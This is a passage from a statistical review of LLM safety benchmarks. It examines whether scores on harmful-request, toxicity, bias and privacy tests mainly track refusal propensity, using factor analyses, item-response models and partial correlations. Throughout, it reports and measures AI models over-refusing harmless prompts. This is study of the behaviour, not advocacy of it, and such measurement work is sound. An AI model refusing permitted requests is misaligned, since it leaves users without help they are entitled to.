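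Errors from phrase matching are most worrying for the third factor. The method can mistake an apologetic but helpful reply for a refusal. Some models apologise more than others, so this error could raise or lower their scores on both AdvBench and Health-ORSC, producing a correlation even if the benchmarks had nothing else in common.

"Contextual harm" is also a strange name for a factor that includes Health-ORSC, because the prompts that Zhang and colleagues generated for that benchmark are harmless. The factor study used 200 of them, but its published method does not specify whether refusals or answers were scored as correct. The positive correlation with AdvBench suggests that refusals were, because a test that rewards answers would probably correlate negatively, as OR-Bench-Hard does with HarmBench. If so, the third factor may be largely another measure of refusal propensity, based on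 health questions and cruder scoring. That would explain its strong correlation with refusal strictness.

Do-Not-Answer is also puzzling because it correlates most strongly with TruthfulQA (0.52). A model that refused everything would pass Do-Not-Answer, so one would expect the benchmark to group with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. But its classifier passes any harmless reply, including a careful answer that corrects a false or dangerous assumption, and such answers might also do well on TruthfulQA. If this guess is right, a benchmark of harmful requests can measure something other than refusal, depending on how models respond and which replies its scorer passes.

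Random error probably affects the truthfulness factor too. When the researchers collected replies from the same models again, a quarter of the marks on TruthfulQA changed in the median case, compared with 2.8% on Do-Not-Answer. Much of this error averages out over TruthfulQA's 817 questions, but any that remains weakens its correlations with the other benchmarks.

Marking methods explain refusal strictness less convincingly. A judge that tended to read hedged answers as refusals could raise a model's HarmBench score and lower its OR-Bench-Hard score. But Cui and colleagues found the same trade-off in an earlier set of models, and they got similar refusal rates from phrase matching and GPT-4. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have released the replies and scores, so another team could mark every benchmark with the same judge and repeat the factor analysis. If contextual harm disappeared and refusal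 strictness remained, the case for two factors would be much stronger.

Of the 192 models, 36 belong to Alibaba's Qwen family and are unlikely to be independent of one another. Only three Claude models, none newer than version 4.5, had replies for all eight benchmarks, and the pool included no GPT-6 model. With so few of the newest frontier models, the pool is poorly suited to showing whether safe-completion training has weakened the link between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

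The study supports a common refusal factor among several tests of harmful and harmless requests. None of its eight benchmarks is devoted to toxicity, bias or privacy, so the study cannot show that the same factor connects those tests with the other components of a typical composite safety score.

### Is refusing harmful requests a single trait?

So far, each benchmark has been treated as a measure of one trait. But HarmBench contains requests for phishing emails, chemical weapons and song lyrics, and a language model may be strict about one and lax about another. Spagliardi and colleagues found that a one-dimensional statistical model reproduced the pass rates of individual prompts with a typical error of at most four percentage points on any benchmark. This close fit would not reveal such differences, because the statistical model has a separate difficulty for every prompt and can match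 the pass rates even if different language models pass different kinds of prompt. Spagliardi and colleagues caution that safety may be more than one trait.

In an audit published in October 2026, Stewart and colleagues tested whether HELM Safety measures "harmful refusal", their term for a model's tendency to decline dangerous or prohibited requests. Of the four relevant datasets, only HarmBench separated the 81 models well enough to analyse, and the average pass rate on it was 67%. They counted a reply as a pass only if both judge models gave it a perfect safety score.

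HarmBench's developers divide its prompts into three groups. In the version that Stewart and colleagues analysed, 199 were standard requests, 99 were contextual requests, which come with a longer passage or scenario, and 100 asked for copyrighted text. The audit compared statistical models that use one ability for all the prompts with ones that use a separate ability for each group. It hid a random fifth of the marks, fitted each statistical model to the rest and measured how well that model predicted the hidden marks, repeating this for five different splits.

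The measure of error was log-loss, which is low when a model gives a high probability to what happened. The last column converts the log-loss into the average probability given to the actual mark, again as a geometric mean.

| Model | Log-loss on hidden marks | Average probability given to the actual mark |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, 2PL | 0.470 | 63% |
| One dimension, equal discrimination (1PL) | 0.330 | 72% |
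| One dimension, with a minimum pass rate (3PL) | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three dimensions, one for each group of prompts | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven dimensions, one for each subject | 0.255 | 77% |

The 2PL result is suspicious. The 1PL is a 2PL in which every prompt has the same discrimination, so the 2PL should fit the training data at least as well, but the published fit statistics imply that it fitted much worse. The estimation procedure apparently failed to find a good solution, the kind of problem Jiang and colleagues describe for small sets of models. The fair comparison is therefore between the 3PL at 0.322 and the three-dimensional model at 0.258. Stewart and colleagues make the same comparison, and the three-dimensional model won on all five splits, whatever the random starting point.

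Models with two to ten dimensions and no information about the groups all had a log-loss of about 0.28, so the method could show that one dimension was too few but could not identify the right number. Seven dimensions based on subjects such as cybercrime and harassment predicted slightly better than three, but required many more parameters.

### The effect of the copyright prompts

The standard and contextual abilities correlate at 0.785 with each other, and at 0.451 and 0.603 respectively with the copyright ability. The copyright correlations are probably lower because success on the copyright prompts depends mostly on memorisation.

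Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright prompts and compared a one-dimensional model with a two-dimensional one. The two-dimensional model still predicted better on every split, but only slightly, with a log-loss of 0.278 versus 0.293. This corresponds to an increase in the average probability given to the actual mark from about 75% to 76%. Moving from one to three dimensions on the full benchmark raised it from 72% to 77%. The two increases are only roughly comparable because the prompts and splits differ.

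The one-dimensional model in this second test was also a 2PL, the type that had fitted badly before. It fitted much better without the copyright prompts, but poor estimation could still explain some of the remaining gap. Stewart and colleagues write that the result does not by itself establish two distinct traits.

Their main conclusion, that the full HarmBench score does not measure one attribute, is well supported. It is much weaker evidence against a common refusal trait, because most of the extra structure comes from prompts that partly test memory, and the standard and contextual abilities share about 62% of their variation (0.785 squared). The eight-benchmark study probably left out the copyright prompts, and this may help explain why HarmBench agreed so closely with SORRY-Bench there. It used 296 HarmBench prompts, of which 196 were standard requests, and the other 100 are about enough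 for only one of the remaining groups.

### Differences between OpenAI and Anthropic

If HarmBench measured a single trait, two models with the same amount of it should have the same chance of passing any given prompt, regardless of which company built them. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. They sorted the models into three bands by overall ability, then checked each prompt for a difference between the companies within the bands. To decide how large a difference had to be to count, they simulated 5,000 sets of results in which the companies did not differ.

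Thirteen of the 398 prompts showed a difference. When the researchers instead matched models on their ability for the relevant group of prompts, only one of them, a contextual request, still showed a difference. With a second statistical method, 17 prompts showed a difference before this change and two did after it.

Suppose one company's models are stricter about copyright and another's are stricter about contextual requests, but their overall abilities are equal. Matching on overall ability makes the first company's models look unusually good on individual copyright prompts and unusually bad on contextual ones. Matching on each ability separately removes both differences.

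The fall from 13 to one is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. The researchers derived the separate abilities from the same prompts they then tested, so those abilities can absorb real differences between the companies. Models from one company also resemble each other, which may have inflated the original 13. When Stewart and colleagues grouped the prompts by subject instead, two prompts about cybercrime still showed a difference, which may reflect different policies at the two companies.

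Models available only through their developers scored 0.776 on average and models with downloadable weights scored 0.507, but the same test found no unusual prompts when it compared the two groups. The gap therefore looks like a general difference in strictness rather than one specific to particular requests.

### Adding tests of reasoning

Neither study included ordinary reasoning benchmarks, so neither could separate refusal from general capability. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, analysed the replies of 100 open-weight models to more than 34,000 questions from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. Ai2 did not specify in advance which benchmark measured what. It found two main dimensions, which it named general reasoning and safety, and both reappeared each time it repeated the analysis.

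The table shows the absolute correlation of each of seven safety benchmarks with the two dimensions. It omits signs because the direction of a fitted dimension is arbitrary.

| Benchmark | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| StrongReject | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| XSTest | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| ToxiGen | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| BBQ | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | 0.89 | 0.21 |

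Six benchmarks correlate with the safety dimension at 0.84 or more. All six consist mainly of harmful requests or jailbreaks, which a model can easily pass by refusing, so "refusal" would describe the dimension at least as well as "safety". The dimension has little to do with reasoning ability, since MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, correlates at 0.97 with the reasoning dimension and only 0.21 with the safety dimension.

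BenchMIRT's results on harmless prompts fit the refusal explanation less well. If the safety dimension were only readiness to refuse, harmless prompts should be strongly related to it in the opposite direction. But Ai2 reports that the 250 harmless prompts in WildJailbreak were more closely associated with general reasoning. A more capable model may be better at recognizing that such a prompt is harmless, which would mean that models refuse these prompts partly because they mistake them for harmful ones. Scores on OR-Bench-Hard, whose prompts were preselected, may depend more on strictness and less on understanding. XSTest, which mixes harmful and harmless prompts, correlates moderately with both dimensions.

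BenchMIRT also supports the HarmBench audit with a different set of models. Results on standard and contextual prompts were both associated with the safety dimension, while results on copyright prompts were much less so. Ai2 correctly predicted 79% of hidden replies from a model's two abilities and a question's properties, compared with 70% from the model's average score on the benchmark alone. However, the average score was slightly better for ranking models on new questions from the same benchmarks.

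The two dimensions depend on the choice of benchmarks. A suite with six reasoning tests and several jailbreak tests is likely to produce a reasoning dimension and a refusal dimension, and a different mix of tests could produce different dimensions. Ai2 also used only models released by March 2025, before OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5.

Three of the ten safety benchmarks do not clearly group with the refusal-based tests. WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security and counts a lack of it as safe, so models that reason better get worse scores. BBQ, the test of social bias, is related to the reasoning dimension almost as strongly as some reasoning benchmarks are, and is nearly unrelated to the safety dimension. ToxiGen, which concerns hostile statements about demographic groups, is only weakly related to either dimension, partly because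 the models averaged 92%, which left little variation to explain.

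## Whether toxicity, bias and privacy scores rise with refusal

The factor studies cover harmful requests well but include few tests of toxicity, bias or privacy. In SSP-Bench, Deniz and colleagues help fill this gap by testing the same 24 models on harmful prompts, harmless prompts, privacy and factual questions. Readers can use their tables to check which other scores are higher in models that refuse harmless prompts more often.

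### How SSP-Bench works

A benchmark with fixed prompts becomes less useful over time, because leading models get nearly full marks and developers may have trained on the public prompts. SSP-Bench generates new prompts instead. A language model drafts harmful prompts from a public database of AI incidents, and uses Wikipedia to write factual questions and harmless prompts that sound risky. Three small models then try each draft. Drafts that all three pass or all three fail do little to distinguish models, so the generator moves on to other topics.

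Automatic checks remove drafts that are off topic or wrongly labelled. From the rest, a program selects mainly the prompts that divided a second group of models most evenly, while keeping the set varied and unlike existing tests. This selection did not use the 24 models in the final ranking. The privacy test instead combines fixed document templates with six kinds of request.

The finished tests contain 1,768 harmful prompts, 684 harmless ones, 1,281 factual questions and 5,000 privacy requests. Two people checked a sample of 200 harmless prompts and both judged 198 harmless, so nearly every refusal of these prompts is an over-refusal. The rankings were also stable when the researchers generated the tests three times, with Kendall's tau between runs averaging 0.93 for harmful prompts and 0.85 for harmless ones. However, choosing prompts that divide models probably exaggerates differences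 in strictness, as it did in the hard subset of OR-Bench.

### Harmful requests

Models that responded safely to more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.836. The five Qwen 3.5 models, for example, were safe on 98 to 99% of harmful prompts but answered only 79 to 84% of harmless ones. GPT-5 did well on both, so Deniz and colleagues go too far in concluding that current training cannot separate the two kinds of request.

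The published correlation covers 20 of the 24 models. Leaving out the four Gemma-3 models reproduces it exactly, while including them lowers it to 0.77. Those four apparently answered a different set of harmful prompts. In the paper's breakdown by type of harm, their cybersecurity failure rates are out of 118 prompts, while every other model's are out of 151.

The safety rates themselves contain a larger inconsistency. The strictest models' rates hardly change between the main results and the table that compares two judges, but Gemma-3-27B's rate falls from 85.5% to 13.5%. The paper attributes both figures to the same judge. A different set of prompts might explain that gap, but it would not explain why GPT-4o falls from 68.0% to 42.0% and Llama 3.3 70B from 51.7% to 26.3%, since their percentages fit a set of 1,768 prompts in both tables.

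The order of the models changes much less than their rates. Across the nineteen models in both tables, safety rates correlate with benign refusal at 0.81 using the main results and 0.78 using the lower figures. The correlation is therefore fairly reliable, but individual safety rates, such as GPT-4o's 68% on harmful prompts, are not.

HELM Safety provides a partial check with older prompts. Deniz and colleagues compared its scores with their own SSP-Bench safety ranking on ten models. Scores on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests correlated with the new ranking (tau about 0.64), and those on Anthropic Red Team correlated less closely (0.42). Scores on XSTest, which penalises over-refusal, correlated negatively (−0.51). However, two of the ten comparisons seem to mix different models, since the HELM scores are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro, while SSP-Bench tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and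 Gemini 3 Flash.

Several well-known model names in the SSP-Bench results refer to smaller versions. "GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini, and "Claude 4.5" is Claude Haiku 4.5. The results therefore provide little evidence about the largest models from those companies.

### Benign refusal and the other scores

The next table extends the comparison to other scores for the same 20 models. All figures except the published 0.84 are new calculations from the paper's tables. A positive number means that models with higher benign refusal rates got better scores. The last column leaves out the five Qwen 3.5 models because they make up a quarter of the pool and their visible reasoning complicates the marking.

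| Score | 20 models | 15 models, without Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All harmful prompts | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Harmful prompts about toxicity (72) | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Harmful prompts about privacy (246) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Withholding personal data in documents | −0.38 | 0.10 |
| Factual questions | −0.28 | −0.20 |
| Privacy service in aiXamine | −0.12 | 0.63 |

With so few models, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.4. The correlations near 0.8 and above are much too large for chance to produce easily, although models from the same developer are not independent.

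### Toxicity

Whether toxicity scores rise with refusal depends on how the test measures toxicity. The 72 toxicity prompts in SSP-Bench are openly harmful requests, and a judge model decides whether each reply is safe. The models that over-refuse most do best on these prompts. Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's two open-weight models gave no unsafe replies, while Gemini 3, which answered every harmless prompt, gave unsafe replies to 47% of the toxicity prompts.

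The two toxicity tests in aiXamine, OpenAI Moderation and Perspective API, scan the reply for abusive language instead, and they show no such pattern. Deniz and colleagues compared each of the nine tests in aiXamine's safety alignment service with the new safety ranking. All seven tests of harmful requests agreed with it to some degree, with tau between 0.19 and 0.66. Tau was −0.16 for OpenAI Moderation, −0.23 for Perspective API and −0.121 for their average. The average of all nine tests had a near-zero correlation with the ranking, which the researchers attribute to "construct mixing", meaning that the service combines tests of two different things whose results cancel out.

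They attribute the negative values to strict models writing too little for the classifiers to score, but this explanation conflicts with aiXamine's published marking rule. Their example is the Qwen 3.5 family, which scored only about 42% on OpenAI Moderation, but other strict models did well. Claude 3.5 refused more harmless prompts than any other model, yet it averaged 99.3 over the nine tests. Even if every mark it lost was on a single toxicity test, it scored at least 93 on that test. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored at least 83 on each toxicity test.

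In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, a study of bias tests, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) ran 154 refusals through toxic-bert, a classifier trained on online comments, and it flagged none.

The near-zero result for the nine-test average seems to come mostly from Qwen 3.5. Models in that family rank in the bottom five places on aiXamine's safety service but take five of the top seven on the new harmful prompts. Without them, the rank correlation between the two rises from −0.04 to 0.65. The HELM comparison also has no Qwen models, and across its ten models aiXamine's average agrees reasonably well with the new ranking (tau 0.467). HELM's own average agrees more closely (0.600), slightly more than its refusal-related tests alone (0.511). Averaging different kinds of test can hide useful differences, but it does not usually make the ranking uninformative.

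Something about Qwen's replies, rather than refusal in general, probably lowers its toxicity scores, and the visible reasoning remains the likeliest cause.

Refusal does not appear to improve toxicity scores in a different pool of models either. In the 2026 audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, models that refused more harmless ToxiGen prompts tended to give slightly more unsafe answers to the toxic ones (a rank correlation of about 0.57, calculated from the published table). Most models answered fewer than 1% of toxic prompts unsafely, so the ranking depends on small differences and a few weak models. Airavata refused half of the harmless prompts but still answered 4.2% of the toxic ones unsafely, and Jais 7B refused 31% and answered 2.4% unsafely. Both models seem poor at telling harmless prompts from toxic ones. If refusal does improve toxicity scores, the effect is too small to detect among models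 that differ this much in quality.

### Bias

SSP-Bench has no bias test of its own, so its only evidence on bias is the comparison with HELM. In that comparison, BBQ scores were nearly unrelated to SSP-Bench's safety ranking (tau 0.067). Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but BenchMIRT found much the same in a larger pool of models.

Two bias tests from aiXamine show how much the link between bias scores and refusal depends on scoring. Deniz and colleagues published results for 16 models in 2025. In those results, the Preference test, which gives credit only for refusals, has a rank correlation of about 0.42 with over-refusal. GenderCARE, which gives credit for kinder wording, has a correlation of about −0.16. With 16 models, neither value is clearly different from zero. But the two tests correlate at −0.17 with each other, so there is little sign that their average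 measures a shared trait. Llama 3.2 1B had the best Preference score, about 60%, and the worst GenderCARE score, about 23%.

Refusals may also be too rare to affect scores on many bias tests. *RedVox* (2026), a benchmark for speech models, originally recorded refusals of requests that invite a stereotype. Its developers dropped the measure from their main results because models seldom refused outright. A model that argued against the stereotype, the ideal response, counted as not refusing.

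*FairI Tales* (2025), a study of bias in Indian contexts, uses refusal as its measure of good behaviour, so a score of this kind would rise with refusal almost by definition. The model has to say which of two identities fits a description, and declining, choosing both or choosing neither all count as refusals. Most of the models seldom refused, but GPT-4o and Mistral 7B were exceptions.

Other researchers remove refusals before scoring. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) introduced eight benchmarks for cases where treating groups differently is correct, and excluded refusals and unreadable answers from the results. Models seldom refused these questions but refused more often on older fairness benchmarks. The eight benchmarks ranked models somewhat differently, and the study generally advises against averaging them. Removing refusals stops a model from earning points by refusing,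 but the remaining answers may be unrepresentative if the model refuses the questions on which it would have shown bias.

*Silenced Biases* (2025) raises a related objection to question-answering tests. If a test accepts "cannot determine", a model can give that answer even when it learned a biased association in training. A good score may then show only that safety training suppresses the biased answer.

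Kashif and colleagues kept refusals in their analysis when they asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions, in situations such as renting out a room or allocating housing assistance. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused, and it did so more often when the person was North Korean. In the first set of prompts, it refused 43 of 60 requests about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In the second set, which asked what action to take, it refused 58 requests about North Koreans and 33 about Americans.

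An audit that filters out refusals would miss this difference. The researchers therefore passed the refusals to seven scoring tools: two word lists, toxic-bert and four judge models. The tools that could distinguish biased replies from unbiased ones mostly rated the refusals as clean. On the first set of prompts, for example, a Llama judge flagged replies about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as replies about Americans. Including the refusals reduced this ratio to 2.03, so North Koreans appeared to be treated more fairly even though fewer prompts about them were answered.

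One word list, HurtLex, did detect the difference, but only because its entry "can" matched "I can't". Removing that entry eliminated the effect. The Llama judge sometimes classified a refusal as unequal service, but it scored one reply at a time, so it could not compare how often the model refused each group. Evaluators can avoid the problem by reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias score.

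This experiment is small, and only one model refused. Some of the North Korean refusals may also reflect caution about sanctions rather than prejudice. But Al Hasan and Biswas found that the same model also refused unevenly on other topics. It refused 16.3% of harmless ToxiGen prompts about Jewish people, compared with 8.6% of harmless prompts overall. A refusal can therefore improve a bias score even when the refusal is itself biased.

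Together, these studies do not support a general link between refusal and bias scores. Refusal raises the score when the grader credits it, and has little or no effect when models rarely refuse or the evaluator discards refusals.

### Privacy

Whether privacy scores rise with refusal appears to depend on the form of the requests, not only on their subject. SSP-Bench includes 246 harmful prompts about privacy and surveillance, and safety on these rises steeply with benign refusal (0.85). Scores on the separate document-based privacy test do not rise with refusal. Qwen3.5-27B gave no unsafe replies to the 246 prompts but withheld the personal data in only 15.7% of the document tasks.

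The average share of replies that leaked data varied widely with the kind of request:

| Request | Average leak rate |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase the document | 93.9% |
| Extract a detail from the text | 89.7% |
| Summarise the document | 88.6% |
| Infer a detail indirectly | 71.8% |
| Redact the document | 40.6% |
| Answer a database-style query | 14.9% |

Deniz and colleagues attribute the differences to how suspicious each request looks, since a structured query for someone's records resembles an attempt to obtain private data and a paraphrase does not.

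Their explanation is plausible, but general readiness to refuse does not account for which models leak data on database queries. Outside the Qwen 3.5 and Gemma-3 families, every model leaked in fewer than 8% of these cases, and the small differences among them were almost unrelated to how often they refused benign requests (0.06). Lenient models such as Grok 4 withheld the data as reliably as strict ones. Most developers seem to have trained their models to recognise this kind of request, regardless of how readily the models refuse others.

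Qwen's visible reasoning also causes marking errors that lower the family's scores. Using a judge model that gave credit for the final answer raised the five Qwen models' scores by 4 to 7 points. They still ranked in the bottom five, so most of their poor result comes from actual leaks, as the test defines them.

Several tests in aiXamine's privacy service are direct requests for private information, which a model passes by declining. Without Qwen 3.5, the service's scores correlate with benign refusal at 0.63, compared with 0.10 for the document tasks. The correlation disappears when Qwen is included, so this link is much less secure than the one for harmful requests. Still, the link is what one would expect if refusal helps mainly on privacy tests with openly suspicious requests.

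### Factual questions

Models that refuse readily also abstain more often, so giving credit for "I don't know" might seem to favour them. A new calculation from the published rates gives a rank correlation of about 0.71 between abstaining on factual questions and refusing harmless requests, or 0.57 without Qwen 3.5. Models that refuse readily may therefore also decline questions that carry no risk, although some models may simply be better at recognising what they don't know.

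Abstention is too rare to affect the ranking, and the overall factual score correlates slightly negatively with refusal of harmless prompts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused more than a fifth of these prompts and had the lowest factual score of the 20 models.

### Which scores share the refusal factor

The form of a test's requests predicts whether its scores rise with refusal better than the type of harm does. Scores rise with refusal on tests with open requests for something harmful, whether the subject is crime, abuse or surveillance. The same is probably true of privacy tests with direct requests for someone's details, and of bias tests that give a model a higher score for declining to choose.

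On this evidence, scores on document-based privacy tests, factual questions and BBQ do not rise with refusal. The evidence is too inconsistent to tell whether scores do on tests that scan replies for toxic language. A composite score for harmfulness, toxicity, bias and privacy could therefore measure mostly refusal or several unrelated things, depending on which test its publisher chose for each.

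## Holding refusal constant in the calculation

A safety score that rises with benign refusal may also measure something else. A partial correlation can help check this by estimating, from three ordinary correlations, how closely two safety scores would agree among models that refuse harmless requests equally often. No published study seems to have done this for a whole suite of safety benchmarks, so all the partial correlations below are new calculations from published figures.

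### The formula

Call the two safety scores X and Y, and the control, here a measure of benign refusal, Z. The partial correlation of X and Y with Z held constant is

r(XY·Z) = [r(XY) − r(XZ) × r(YZ)] / √{[1 − r(XZ)²] × [1 − r(YZ)²]}

The first term, r(XY), is the ordinary correlation between the two scores. The product r(XZ) × r(YZ) is the correlation they would have if Z were their only link, and subtracting it leaves the part that Z does not account for. In the denominator, 1 − r(XZ)² is the share of the variation in X left after removing its straight-line relation with Z, and 1 − r(YZ)² is the same for Y. Dividing by the square root of their product returns the result to the scale from −1 to +1.

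An analyst can get the same result with regression by fitting one straight line that predicts X from Z and another that predicts Y from Z, then correlating the residuals. Residuals are the differences between actual and predicted scores.

A control variable can explain a correlation between two scores only if it is related to both. If benign refusal correlates at 0.9 with one score and at zero with the other, the product of those two correlations is zero, so the calculation subtracts nothing from the correlation between the scores.

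### HarmBench and SORRY-Bench

Among the 134 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used for their factor analysis, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard, which gives higher scores for answering harmless requests, correlates at −0.77 with HarmBench and −0.67 with SORRY-Bench. Subtracting the product of these two correlations, 0.52, from 0.89 leaves 0.37. OR-Bench-Hard leaves 41% of the variance in HarmBench scores and 55% of the variance in SORRY-Bench scores unexplained, and the square root of the product of these shares is 0.47. Dividing 0.37 by 0.47 gives a partial correlation of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.72 to 0.85.

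The fall from 0.89 to 0.79 understates how much of the correlation refusal accounts for. The product of the two scores' correlations with OR-Bench-Hard is 0.52, which is 58% of the original 0.89, so OR-Bench-Hard accounts for more than half of the correlation. The partial correlation stays high because it describes only the variation that remains. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* explains that a squared partial correlation is the share of the remaining variation in one score that the other can explain. Here that share is 62%, but the remainder is only about half of the original variation. An evaluator should therefore report both the partial correlation and the share of the original correlation that the control accounts for.

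### An unreliable control removes too little

OR-Bench-Hard measures refusal propensity imperfectly, which makes the 0.79 too high. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Both rise on hot days, so they correlated at 0.49 over 120 days. Holding the recorded temperature constant reduced the correlation to −0.02. Holding people's ratings of the heat constant, which tracked the temperature only loosely, reduced it only to 0.33, which was still statistically significant. This false association appeared in 92% of 10,000 repeats of the simulation. A larger sample makes the error more likely because the leftover association is easier to detect.

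Reliability is the share of variation in a measure that comes from the quantity it is supposed to measure. The ratings of heat had a reliability of 0.40. Sorjonen, Melin and Ingre (2020), in *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect*, reproduce a formula by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that relates a partial correlation to the reliability of the control. Rearranged to correct for a control with reliability λ, it becomes

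corrected r(XY·Z) = [r(XY) − r(XZ) × r(YZ) / λ] / √{[1 − r(XZ)² / λ] × [1 − r(YZ)² / λ]}

With λ = 1, this is the ordinary formula. The table applies it to HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

| Assumed reliability of OR-Bench-Hard | Partial correlation | Share of the original 0.89 accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.79 | 58% |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 72% |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 83% |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 97% |

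The bottom row shows why the partial correlation can mislead when read alone. Refusal would account for nearly all of the original correlation, yet the partial correlation would still be 0.55, because it would describe only the tiny amount of variation in the scores that refusal doesn't explain.

The partial correlation would reach zero only if OR-Bench-Hard had a reliability of 0.58. At that reliability, the test that correlates at −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard would have to correlate at 1.01 with refusal propensity itself, which is impossible. At possible reliabilities, the corrected partial correlation never falls below about 0.51. However, 1.01 is so close to 1 that rounding or sampling error in the published correlations could account for the excess. A pure refusal explanation therefore remains possible only if OR-Bench-Hard is a mediocre measure of refusal propensity and HarmBench or SORRY-Bench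 is an almost perfect one.

Sorjonen and colleagues also give a formula for how reliable a control must be before one can conclude that the remaining association is not just due to poor measurement. For these three correlations, the reliability must be at least 0.61.

Nobody has published the reliability of OR-Bench-Hard as a measure of refusal propensity. If two tests measure the same quantity equally well and their errors are unrelated, their correlation equals the reliability of each, so correlations between over-refusal tests give a rough estimate. In Deniz and colleagues' figures, scores on their newly written harmless prompts have an ordinary correlation of 0.82 with OR-Bench, 0.58 with the harmless part of WildGuard and 0.50 with OKTest. A reliability of 0.7 is therefore a reasonable guess for OR-Bench-Hard, and would mean that refusal accounts for about five-sixths of the agreement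 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

The correction assumes that anything other than refusal propensity that affects OR-Bench-Hard scores is unrelated to the two safety scores. This assumption could be wrong, since a model that recognises harm well should do better on all three tests.

### Safety and privacy scores in aiXamine

The second case uses aiXamine's existing scores for the 24 models in the SSP-Bench paper. Safety alignment and privacy correlate at 0.83, which looks like good evidence of a shared trait. Both correlate only weakly with benign refusal, as measured by aiXamine's over-refusal service (−0.07 for safety and −0.13 for privacy), so holding benign refusal constant leaves the correlation between them at 0.83 (interval 0.64 to 0.93).

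Much of this agreement comes from the five Qwen 3.5 models, which have the five lowest safety scores and five of the six lowest privacy scores, possibly because of how the tests mark their visible reasoning. Among the other 19 models, the correlation between safety and privacy is 0.64. Safety rises clearly with benign refusal in this group (0.55), but privacy rises only weakly (0.24), so the partial correlation holding benign refusal constant is 0.63 (0.23 to 0.85). It is still 0.63 after correcting for measurement error in benign refusal, assuming a reliability of 0.7.

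The choice of control matters more. The over-refusal service in aiXamine includes XSTest, which also gives models marks for refusing unsafe prompts. The harmless prompts that Deniz and colleagues wrote for SSP-Bench avoid this problem. The table gives results for both controls, first using the models' scores and then their ranks. Each cell shows the correlation before and after holding benign refusal constant.

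| Models | Control | Using scores | Using ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 | aiXamine over-refusal service | 0.83 → 0.83 | 0.86 → 0.87 |
| All 24 | New harmless prompts | 0.83 → 0.83 | 0.86 → 0.86 |
| 19, without Qwen 3.5 | aiXamine over-refusal service | 0.64 → 0.63 | 0.77 → 0.75 |
| 19, without Qwen 3.5 | New harmless prompts | 0.64 → 0.56 | 0.77 → 0.52 |

With all 24 models, refusal explains little or nothing in any version of the calculation. Without Qwen, it explains between about 20% of the original correlation (using scores and the aiXamine control) and about 70% (using ranks and the new prompts). Scores and ranks give different results because benign refusal rates on the new prompts are very uneven. Fourteen of the 19 models refused fewer than 4% of these prompts, while Claude 3.5 refused 32%. A correlation of scores depends heavily on a few strict models, whereas ranking gives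 the gap between 0.4% and 1.3% as much weight as the gap between 13% and 22%.

A simpler check is to compare only models that refuse about equally often. Among the 14 models that refused fewer than 4% of the new harmless prompts, the aiXamine safety and privacy scores still have a rank correlation of 0.70. Such small differences in refusal are unlikely to explain that much agreement, so the two scores probably share something besides refusal. It could be capability, a developer's general care over safety training, or a quirk of the scoring.

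### Safety and privacy on new prompts

The results for the same 24 models are very different on SSP-Bench's own tests. Safety on the new harmful prompts has a correlation of −0.39 with withholding personal data in documents. Models that refused more harmless prompts tended to be safer on the harmful prompts (correlation 0.69) but to leak more personal data (correlation −0.39 with withholding it). Holding benign refusal constant changes the correlation between safety and privacy from −0.39 to −0.18 (interval −0.55 to 0.25). Without Qwen 3.5, the same adjustment changes it from 0.04 to −0.14 (interval −0.57 to 0.35).

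Here there is no positive agreement for refusal to explain. If anything, refusal produces some of the disagreement, mainly because the Qwen 3.5 models refuse harmful requests strictly but handle documents carelessly.

The correlation after adjusting for refusal is very uncertain. With ranks, the adjustment moves it only from −0.40 to −0.34. Leaving out the four Gemma-3 models, which seem to have answered a different set of harmful prompts, gives a partial correlation of almost exactly zero. All of these values lie inside the interval from −0.55 to 0.25, and none is evidence of a shared safety trait.

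### Curves and ceilings

A partial correlation removes only a straight-line relation with the control variable. In OR-Bench, the relation between refusals of harmless and toxic prompts is curved, since a model that already refuses 98% of toxic prompts cannot refuse many more, however strict it becomes. Cui and colleagues drew a quadratic curve to show the trend across their 32 models.

A partial correlation can be misleading when the relationship between refusal and safety scores is curved. Suppose, as an extreme example, that five models refuse 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40% of harmless requests and score 50, 80, 92, 97 and 99 on each of two safety tests. Refusal completely determines both scores, but a straight line fits them badly. The line misses by the same amounts on both tests, so the residuals are identical and the partial correlation is 1, the value one would expect if refusal explained nothing.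 Replacing the refusal rates and scores with ranks would expose the mistake, because the models rank in the same order on all three measures.

The SSP-Bench data have a milder version of this problem. A straight line fitted to the 24 models predicts a safety rate of 75.8% for a model that refuses no harmless prompts, plus 1.07 points for every point of benign refusal. The line predicts 110% for Claude 3.5, which refused 32.2% of harmless prompts. Its actual safety rate was 99.3%, close to the maximum, but the residual of −11 points makes the model look unusually unsafe for its strictness.

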